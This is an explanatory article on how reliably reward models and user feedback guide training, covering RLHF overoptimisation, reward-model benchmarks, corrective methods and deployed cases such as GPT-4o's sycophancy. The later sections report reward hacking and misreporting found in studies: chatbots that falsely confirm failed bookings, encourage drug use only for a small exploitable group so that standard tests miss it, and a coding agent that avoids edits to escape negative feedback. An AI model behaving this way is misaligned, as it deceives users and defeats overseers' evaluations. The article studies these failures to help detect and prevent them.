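Chen and colleagues applied the method to a trial at the University of Michigan's medical centre, which randomly assigned check-in phone calls to some of 1,518 discharged patients. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer readmission model from the software company Epic predicted better than the LACE index, the score the hospital already used. The table shows how many patients each method needed for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement.

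| Method | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Control group only | Over 1,000, of whom 423 were controls |
| Simple average of both groups | Close to 500 |
| Nuisance parameter weighting | 200 |

A method biased in favour of Epic's model would also need fewer patients, so these numbers alone do not prove that the new method is better. The simple average, which is known to be biased, also did well on this test. A second dataset, on antibiotic resistance, provides stronger evidence because laboratory tests recorded the outcome under both treatments and the correct ranking of 31 models was known. With samples of up to 1,000 patients, nuisance parameter weighting ranked the models more accurately than the control group alone, while the simple average did worse.

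### Accuracy and the value of using a model

The Michigan comparison can show which model better predicts whether patients would be readmitted without a phone call, but not which model would prevent more readmissions if the hospital used it to decide whom to call.

Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, explain how the two questions are related. Suppose a hospital tests an alert on old records, from before it introduced the intervention. The number of events that the alert would have correctly predicted is the most that it could have prevented. If the intervention multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor ρ, then

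events prevented = (1 − ρ) × events correctly predicted.

If treatment prevents the same fraction ρ of the events caught by each model, the more sensitive model is more useful, even if nobody knows ρ. With ρ = 0.5, for example, treatment prevents 50 events if a model catches 100, and 40 if it catches 80. Sensitivity doesn't reliably show which model is more useful when some patients respond better than others. Suppose two models each catch 100 of 200 future events, so both have a sensitivity of 50%. One mostly finds patients who are too ill to be helped, and treatment prevents 10 of the events it catches. The other finds patients who respond well, and treatment prevents 60.

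The benefit also depends on what doctors do with the predictions. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats each way of using a model as a policy g with a value V(g). The policy specifies whether doctors consult the model, how they respond to its recommendations, and whether patients get the treatment their doctors intend. The effect of using the model is V(g) − V(g₀), where g₀ is care without it. In the radiotherapy example, survival is 40% with the model and 55% without it, a loss of 15 percentage points, although the AUC rose by 0.16.

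This effect depends on which of the model's recommendations doctors follow, not just how many. Suppose a model recommends treatment for 100 patients, of whom treatment would save 20, and doctors follow 80% of the recommendations. Treatment still saves 20 lives if the 20 patients whose recommendations are overruled would not have benefited, but it saves none if they are the 20 who would have.

Hospital records may not show whether doctors used the model. Yang and colleagues point out that a doctor may choose the recommended treatment without having seen the recommendation, and that a risk score stored in a database may not have reached the doctor before the decision.

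## How reliable is a reward model on the policy trained against it?

A reward model has a more direct effect than a hospital's risk model, which informs doctors who then decide what to do. Training pushes another model towards the outputs the reward model scores highly, so the scores have to be right for outputs that did not exist when developers built the reward model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training chatbots. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. This starting model writes two answers to each of many prompts, people pick the better answer in each pair, and a reward model learns from their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

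### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(a) − R(b)])),

where R(a) is the score of answer a. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log P over the answers people actually chose. If the model gave the chosen answer an 88% chance, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss, and if it gave a 12% chance, the comparison adds 2.13. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

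The reward model is trained only on people's comparisons of answers from the starting model. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes this as a distribution shift, meaning that the reward model learned from one distribution of outputs and is now used to score another.

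### How a rare error becomes common

To keep the policy close to the starting model, developers usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions. The policy π then maximises

E_π[R(y)] − β E_π[log(π(y) / π₀(y))],

where y is an output, π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

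where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, note that the objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first part does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose every output deserves a score of 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly except one, which it scores at 0.5. The starting model produces that output once in 1,000 times. With β = 0.1, training multiplies its probability by exp(5), or about 148, before normalising. After normalising, the probability is 0.148 / (0.999 + 0.148), or about 13%.

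| Penalty strength β | Share of the overrated output after training | Average overestimate of the policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.065 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 |

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the error. In fresh pairs of answers from the starting model, the overrated output appears in about 0.2% of comparisons, so it can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. As with the winner's curse, training selects outputs partly because the reward model overrates them. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that, for the exponential formula, a small prediction error on the starting model's outputs does not guarantee a good resulting policy.

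Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a limit on how far the average score can be wrong:

error on the policy's outputs ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training data),

where C is the square root of the average squared importance weight. In the example with β = 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.00025 and C is about 4.2, so the limit is 0.066. The actual overestimate is 0.065, almost the worst possible, because the whole error falls on the output whose share grows most. Developers can't usually calculate this limit, since pairwise choices do not reveal the true scores.

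Suppose the overrated output, harmless so far, instead deserves −1 and still gets 0.5. The mean squared error on the starting model's outputs is only about 0.002. But with β = 0.05, this output makes up 96% of what the trained policy produces, and the policy's true average score is about −0.96. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). As Ackermann and colleagues summarise it, a reward model with a small training error can still produce a policy with high regret, meaning it earns far less than the best policy would.

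### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means training against a reward model past the point where true quality stops rising. The best-known measurements come from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human grading is expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimised policies against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in gold score with the curve

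gain = d (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants for each reward model. If a is three times b, for example, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 55 and is back where it started at about 400.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also cite that study's findings that more comparison data and larger reward models both reduced overoptimisation, while policy size did not affect the shape of the curve. The gold-model design is still the usual one for such experiments. It makes repeated measurement affordable, but it can only show whether a policy exploits the difference between two reward models. If the gold model shares a mistake with the smaller one, a policy that exploits the mistake will appear to have improved.

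### What benchmarks predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, *REWARDBENCH 2*, from 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They then tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice.

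Benchmark scores predict how well reward models perform in one use, best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. In one study, researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and had 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

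The benchmark was a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same Tulu model, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability before this training, against 17 reward models. The table shows five of the runs. Its two right-hand columns use different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Score with best of 16 | Score after reinforcement learning |
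|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on a different set of prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but training against it barely improved the policy. A much lower-scoring one gave the best result. The outcome depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same fine-tuned model. Llama 8B Instruct and Tulu share a Meta base model, but fine-tuning them separately was enough to make training less effective. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used in reinforcement learning also hurt the results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward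 model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

One reason for the difference may be that best-of-N selection amplifies errors less. Choosing among 16 answers can raise the probability of any answer at most 16-fold. The overrated output in the earlier example would rise from 0.1% to about 1.6%, compared with 13% under reinforcement learning with β = 0.1. The Llama-based reward model chose well among the Tulu model's original answers. This suggests that the problem arose only when training changed those answers, though the experiment does not establish this.

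### Accurate but slow teachers

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If the better of two answers gets 0.501 and the worse gets 0.500, the ranking is correct but the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

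This follows from the policy gradient, which is the average of each reward multiplied by ∇ log π. Because ∇ log π itself averages to zero, equal rewards for every output produce no gradient, and nearly equal rewards produce a very small one. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, where the variance is taken over the answers that the starting policy is likely to give. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold.

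They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using another reward model as the source of true scores. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the starting policy and from other models. They also made a sixth that ranked every answer correctly but gave likely answers similar scores. After adjusting all six to a common scale, they ran reinforcement learning with each.

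The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them designed to break the link between accuracy and learning, and they describe early training. With longer training, policies trained on the less accurate reward models stopped improving sooner, and their true scores could fall.

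The same experiment shows that a reward model's accuracy on other models' answers can be a misleading guide to its accuracy on the policy's answers. The reward model trained only on other models' answers ranked 76% of pairs correctly on such answers, but only 59% on pairs from the policy it was about to train. The one trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63% correctly on other models' answers and 66% on the policy's. Choosing between the two with a benchmark of other models' answers would therefore have selected the one that was less accurate on the policy.

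Variance also depends on the policy, because different policies are likely to give different answers. Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models and found that the best reward model varied between language models. A public ranking of reward models cannot reflect this, because it gives every developer the same order.

### Testing on the policy's own outputs

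A more direct test is to score the policy's own outputs with the reward model and compare those scores with an independent judgment. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this during training, for policies that an AI judge grades against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, this training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family both grade the current policy on unfamiliar prompts. The "overclaim fraction" is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects, so two such criteria out of ten give 20%. The paper notes that the stronger judge can also be wrong.

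Sometimes such a test shows that the reward model has failed completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a model that judges camera images gave rising scores throughout training on a robot assembly task, although the robot never completed the task. Any check of the true success rate would have revealed this.

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that is harder to notice. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it against Robometer, a reward model that scores video frames. The robot got better at the task, but it also opened the upper drawer instead more often. The table shows the changes in percentage points, from starting rates of 17.2% for success and 14.1% for opening the wrong drawer.

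| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

These outcomes come from the simulator's records, so they don't depend on either reward model. The problem also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion (120 trials per condition).

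Robometer was barely better than guessing at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, with an AUC of 0.54. It would still have passed two common checks, since success rose during training and its overall AUC was 0.85. The overall AUC was high because about 83% of the original failures were attempts that achieved little, which Robometer easily scored below successes.

The exponential formula explains why both outcomes became more common. When the penalty is strong enough that training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome's share grows if its average score is above the average for all the policy's attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both outcomes, even though wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes.

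This suggests a test that a developer can run before training. The developer has the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, labels the outcomes, and checks whether the reward model scores any kind of failure above the attempts it could replace. The test took 120 to 512 attempts in the paper, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It gave the right answer in all nine of the paper's studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. In a second task, stacking a cube, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

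However, the developer has to name the failure in advance, and the starting policy has to fail that way often enough to measure. Wrong-drawer failures made up 14% of its attempts. An exploit that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would probably be missing from a sample of 500.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, they moved every object that the instruction had not named back to its original place, rendered the images again, and scored the new images. A robot that had opened only the wrong drawer then got no credit. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The fix requires a simulator that can undo part of an attempt, which a developer training a chatbot does not have.

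### Reusing old comparisons

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the reward model without collecting new answers or new human choices. They start from the fact that a reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, so the best approximation depends on which outputs it has to fit.

Suppose answers get better with length up to 200 words and worse after that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the starting model's answers have 50 to 150 words, the best line slopes upward. Training then pushes the policy towards answers of 250 to 350 words, where the best line slopes downward. The usual estimate is therefore inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers, it does not approach the reward model that would best fit the current policy's outputs.

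Their remedy is to give each old comparison an importance weight. For a pair of answers a and b to a prompt s, the weight is

w = [π(a | s) π(b | s)] / [π₀(a | s) π₀(b | s)],

where π is the current policy. People's choice between two given answers does not depend on which model wrote them, so the probability of that choice cancels. Minimising the weighted loss approaches the best reward model for the current policy as the data grow, provided the weights have an upper limit.

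Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) works in stages because refitting the reward model after every small policy change would take too much computation.

1. Train a reward model on the original comparisons in the usual way.
2. Train the policy against it, typically on 100,000 generated answers.
3. Calculate new weights for the original comparisons and train a new reward model with them.
4. Continue training the policy with the new reward model. The KL penalty now measures departures from the policy at the end of the previous stage instead of from the starting model.
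5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. A larger reward model supplied the preferences and evaluated the results. The table shows how often this larger model rated the trained policy's answer above a reference answer from the dataset, after three stages of OCRM.

| Task and language model | Standard reinforcement learning | OCRM |
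|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large on summaries but small on chat. The first row averages several runs, and the others come from one run each. The 28-point gain in the second row partly reflects a weak baseline, since a simpler method that trains directly on the comparisons reached 64.8% there. OCRM needs only modest extra computing. In one comparison, training took 653 minutes instead of 549.

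It is less clear that the importance weights caused the improvement. Each weight is a product over every token in two answers, so its variance can be very large. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so a maximum ten times larger requires about 100 times as much data for the same guarantee. Ackermann and colleagues control the variance in their language-model experiments by raising the weights to the power 0.001. A weight of 1,000,000 then becomes about 1.014, so the new reward model trains on almost the same data as the old one. They describe this as roughly a geometric mean of the token ratios for short chat answers, and acknowledge that it brings back some bias.

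A further experiment with Pythia 1B, run once, tested some parts of the method separately. Standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Keeping the original reward model but moving the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference point therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Stronger weights did not clearly help, as win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% for powers between 0.001 and 0.03, without a consistent trend. Retraining the reward model with every weight set to 1 would test what the weights add.

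A small artificial problem with a two-dimensional action, where the researchers used the weights at full strength, gives better evidence for the weights themselves. Standard training stalled, while three rounds of correction brought the policy close to the best possible result. With long answers, another limitation is that the weights can only reuse existing comparisons. If developers collected 1,000 pairs from the starting model, the overrated output in the earlier example would appear about twice on average, with a 14% chance of not appearing at all.

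### Stronger penalties

Strengthening the KL penalty is simpler than retraining or reweighting. In the earlier example, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the overrated output's share from 13% to 1.2%. But a stronger penalty also limits real improvements. If another output were equally rare and its score of 0.5 were correct, the penalty would reduce its share just as much.

Luo and colleagues followed the drawer robot through training and found that wrong-drawer failures increased with the KL divergence at every checkpoint, so gentler optimisation only delayed them. Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, found that the default penalty in their summarisation task was too strong. Weakening it improved standard training, but OCRM still did better.

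A small divergence does not prove that a policy is safe either. With β = 0.1, the policy in the example has a KL divergence of only about 0.5 from the starting model, yet 13% of the time it produces the output that the reward model gets wrong. Developers can measure the divergence with little compute, but it does not show whether the outputs that became more common are good.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

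The most direct remedy is to ask people to compare the current policy's answers. In the example with β = 0.1, 1,000 new pairs would contain the overrated output about 260 times instead of twice. The error is easy to find and correct because training has made it common. Iterated RLHF repeats this process. In each round, the latest policy writes new answers, people compare them, and developers train a new reward model and then train the policy against it.

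Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of iterated RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters to supply the true scores. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and most set-ups ran with eight random seeds. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence, and the trained reward model's scores were closer to the true ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every set-up.

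Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. One reason is probably that a corrected mistake soon disappears from the policy's answers, so a reward model trained only on the latest answers has little data to prevent the mistake from returning. With pooling, each reward model takes more compute to train, because the data grow with every round. Averaging the scores of successive reward models worked less well than pooling when the models were small, but came closer when they were larger.

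Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was also the most reliable choice. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised. This seems to conflict with OCRM, which continues from the latest policy and does well, but OCRM's larger penalty may explain the difference. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, while most of the Pythia experiments with OCRM used 0.05, so their policies could move much further towards a reward model's mistakes before the next correction. The comparison is only rough because the two studies used different reward models, whose scores may be on different scales.

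Collecting new comparisons costs more than reweighting old ones, but new comparisons can cover outputs that the old data may lack. They correct the reward model only as far as raters can still recognise a good answer, which is less certain when training has also made the answers more persuasive.

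## What do user reactions measure when the policy can influence them?

A company whose product is in use can learn from its users as well as from paid raters. Users accept or reject suggestions, press thumbs-up, and return the next day or stay away. But the policy can improve these measures without serving users better, because it can affect which reactions are recorded, mislead users, or change what they want.

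A travel assistant could raise its share of thumbs-up ratings in several ways. It could ask for a rating only after a booking has gone smoothly, which would make the ratings sincere but unrepresentative. It could tell users that a failed booking succeeded, though users who approved would take the rating back on learning the facts. Or it could gradually give users a taste for the kind of holiday it is good at booking. Those users might learn every fact and still stand by their ratings, so it is much less clear that these ratings are wrong.

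### Reactions that never enter the record

Cursor's new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. To see how such a change affects the reward, suppose the old version showed 500 suggestions per 1,000 requests and users accepted 30% of them.

| Per 1,000 requests | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 500 | 395 |
| Accepted | 150 | 152 |
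| Rejected | 350 | 243 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 38% |
| Reward (0.75 per acceptance, −0.25 per rejection) | 25 | 53 |

The reward doubles although users accept only two more suggestions. Whether the doubling fairly reflects the improvement depends on how much an unwanted suggestion bothers a programmer. The designers chose the penalty of 0.25 rather than measuring it from users.

Acceptance rates are also a poor way to compare products, because the policy controls how many suggestions are shown, which is the rate's denominator. Jackson and colleagues mention that in 2022 the rival GitHub Copilot withheld a suggestion when a separate model scored it below 15%. Raising such a cutoff would normally raise the acceptance rate, even if the product generated the same suggestions.

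Cursor retrains Composer, its coding agent, in five-hour cycles. In each cycle, software on users' machines turns their actions into reward signals, and Cursor then updates the model using billions of tokens from these interactions.

Composer's two exploits, the invalid tool calls and the clarifying questions, kept bad outcomes out of the data. Asking questions is often right, but Jackson and colleagues explain that the reward never began to favour editing again, however many questions Composer asked. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

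An agent that avoids risky edits can also look better in an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly assigned users. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep half, for a total of 82 kept out of 100. If the agent asks questions instead of making the risky edits, users keep 72 of 80. The rate rises from 82% to 90%, but the number of useful edits falls by ten.

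Cursor reported that the improved Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code more often, but it did not state the denominator. Dissatisfied replies fell, which is some reassurance, since a user who wanted an edit and got a question could still complain. But the improved version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain part of that fall.

Chatbot users rarely give reactions, so most are missing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* found that people often used the "love" reaction to end conversations warmly. It also compared three versions of Meta's chatbot on live users, each trained with a different weight on a reward model that predicts this reaction.

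| Weight on predicted love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The trained versions learned to end conversations and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained one sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing.

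This differs from ordinary overoptimisation because the reward model predicted love reactions well. Its average scores had correlated at 0.95 with changes in live love reactions across ten earlier versions, none trained directly on it, and love reactions rose when Meta trained on those scores. But they were a poor measure of whether the answer had helped.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in thumbs-up reactions to Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. A model trained to predict these reactions therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. The share of positive reactions also varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict reactions from the type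 of conversation instead of the quality of the reply. The team concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help select training examples.

Measures of product use can have the same denominator problem. Nie and colleagues define engagement depth as total engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at all. Suppose 40 users send ten messages each and 60 send one each, an average of 4.6. If a new version drives away half of the users who send one message, the average rises to 6.1, although total messages fall from 460 to 430. They also report engagement breadth, which averages over everyone in the test and so would fall.

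### Approval won by misleading the user

Even when the record is complete, users can approve of an answer because they don't know what is wrong with it. Williams and Carroll studied this in 2024 with simulated users played by language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it towards the highly rated conversations and away from the low-rated ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

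In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, users wanted approval for things like drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. The original model had done almost none of this, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

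Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. In a second version of the therapy experiment, only a minority of users rewarded it, and their background descriptions hinted that they belonged to this group. Even when the group made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise its members and encourage their drug use, while giving everyone else sound advice.

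A chatbot can gain approval by exploiting a small minority of users without losing any from the rest. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and 98% approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98% approval and encouraging everyone gets 2%, but a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets 100%. Average approval rises by only two percentage points, and an inspector who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

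Standard evaluations mostly missed the problem. Williams and Carroll ran the trained models on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. The scores often didn't change, even when every simulated user was exploitable. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were no different from the original model's. The test prompts lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

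The researchers also tried two remedies:

- **Mixing in safety data.** Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. The models did score better on the public tests, which could make a developer wrongly confident.
- **Filtering the conversations.** A second language model removed those it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

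The experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how common such users are. The researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable, and they say one setting, where the user acts on the chatbot's advice and then rates it, is unrealistic. They cite a separate user study from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

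### What real users approve of

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides more evidence about real people. In its experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. The difference was the same for hypothetical situations and live conversations. The paper also found that sycophantic answers can worsen people's judgment. Although a 9% difference hardly matters in one rating, training responds to any difference that recurs across thousands of ratings.

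*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Language models classified each conversation by its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. The most common cause was Claude agreeing with something the user already believed, such as an elaborate theory of persecution, and Claude rarely invented falsehoods outright.

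Conversations with the potential for distortion received thumbs-up ratings more often than the average conversation. The distortion may not have caused the approval, since people who seek validation may also rate more generously. But training on those ratings would reward such conversations either way.

The study also shows why waiting for complaints is not enough. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief and, in many cases, acted on it. Most of these users still held the belief, so they had no reason to complain. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. A rating given when the draft appeared would not reflect that regret, and people who regret a message may never return to say so.

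### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a deployed chatbot becoming too agreeable involved GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

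Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' positive reactions and released the update. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that this version had won because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

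The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

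The A/B test may have accurately measured whether users liked the new version and how they used it. OpenAI later wrote that the test lacked signals that would have shown sycophancy in enough detail. OpenAI now plans to block releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results are good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

It is less certain how much the thumbs-up data contributed. People rate sycophantic answers more highly, so rewarding thumbs-ups could plausibly make a model more sycophantic, but OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with and without the new reward.

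### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from users. They argue that when a model cheats in a simulated environment, it gets a higher score and nothing shows that the score is wrong. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempt to cheat becomes in effect a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

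That condition is more plausible for code than for personal advice. A programmer who accepts a bad edit will often find out when the program fails, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a partner is manipulative has no comparable way to test the answer. Consistent with this difference, *Who's in Charge?* found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

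Even in Cursor's own example, user reactions did not curb the excess of clarifying questions, and the policy kept being rewarded for them until staff noticed that edits were declining. For longer tasks, Cursor expects feedback to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help only with errors users can see in the result.

The GPT-4o case supports both sides. User feedback helped expose the problem within days of the full release. But the reactions of real users in the earlier A/B test had helped persuade OpenAI to release the model.

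### Changing what people want

A news site can improve its click predictions by making its readership easier to predict. This could happen because readers' interests change or because some kinds of reader leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in the data it receives.

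Krueger and colleagues study when training will encourage such shifts. If a recommender learns only from the next click, it is not rewarded for making later clicks easier to predict. The incentive to do so exists but is "hidden" from the learner. They show that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal it. They test this with a game in which the reward depends on the learner's current and previous actions.

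| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1. It represents any action that gives up some immediate reward to make the future environment more favourable. A learner that maximises only the current reward should always defect, and simple learners trained in the ordinary way nearly always did.

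The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often spread when the population was large. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate created better conditions for themselves, so they scored higher and the procedure copied them.

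In a simulated news site, the same procedure made the recommenders accurate sooner and changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Once accuracy passed about 60%, the procedure caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The simulation assumes that seeing a topic increases a reader's interest in it, so it cannot show how strongly real readers respond.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner improved its environment, the next learner there got the benefit. This "context swapping" mostly worked in the game but not on the simulated news site.

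Companies may create a similar incentive when they choose between chatbot versions. Nie and colleagues trained their chatbots on single replies but compared each new version with the current one in seven-day tests of engagement. Training would not reward a version for making people more attached to it over the week, but that version would do better in the test. Their results don't show that this happened.

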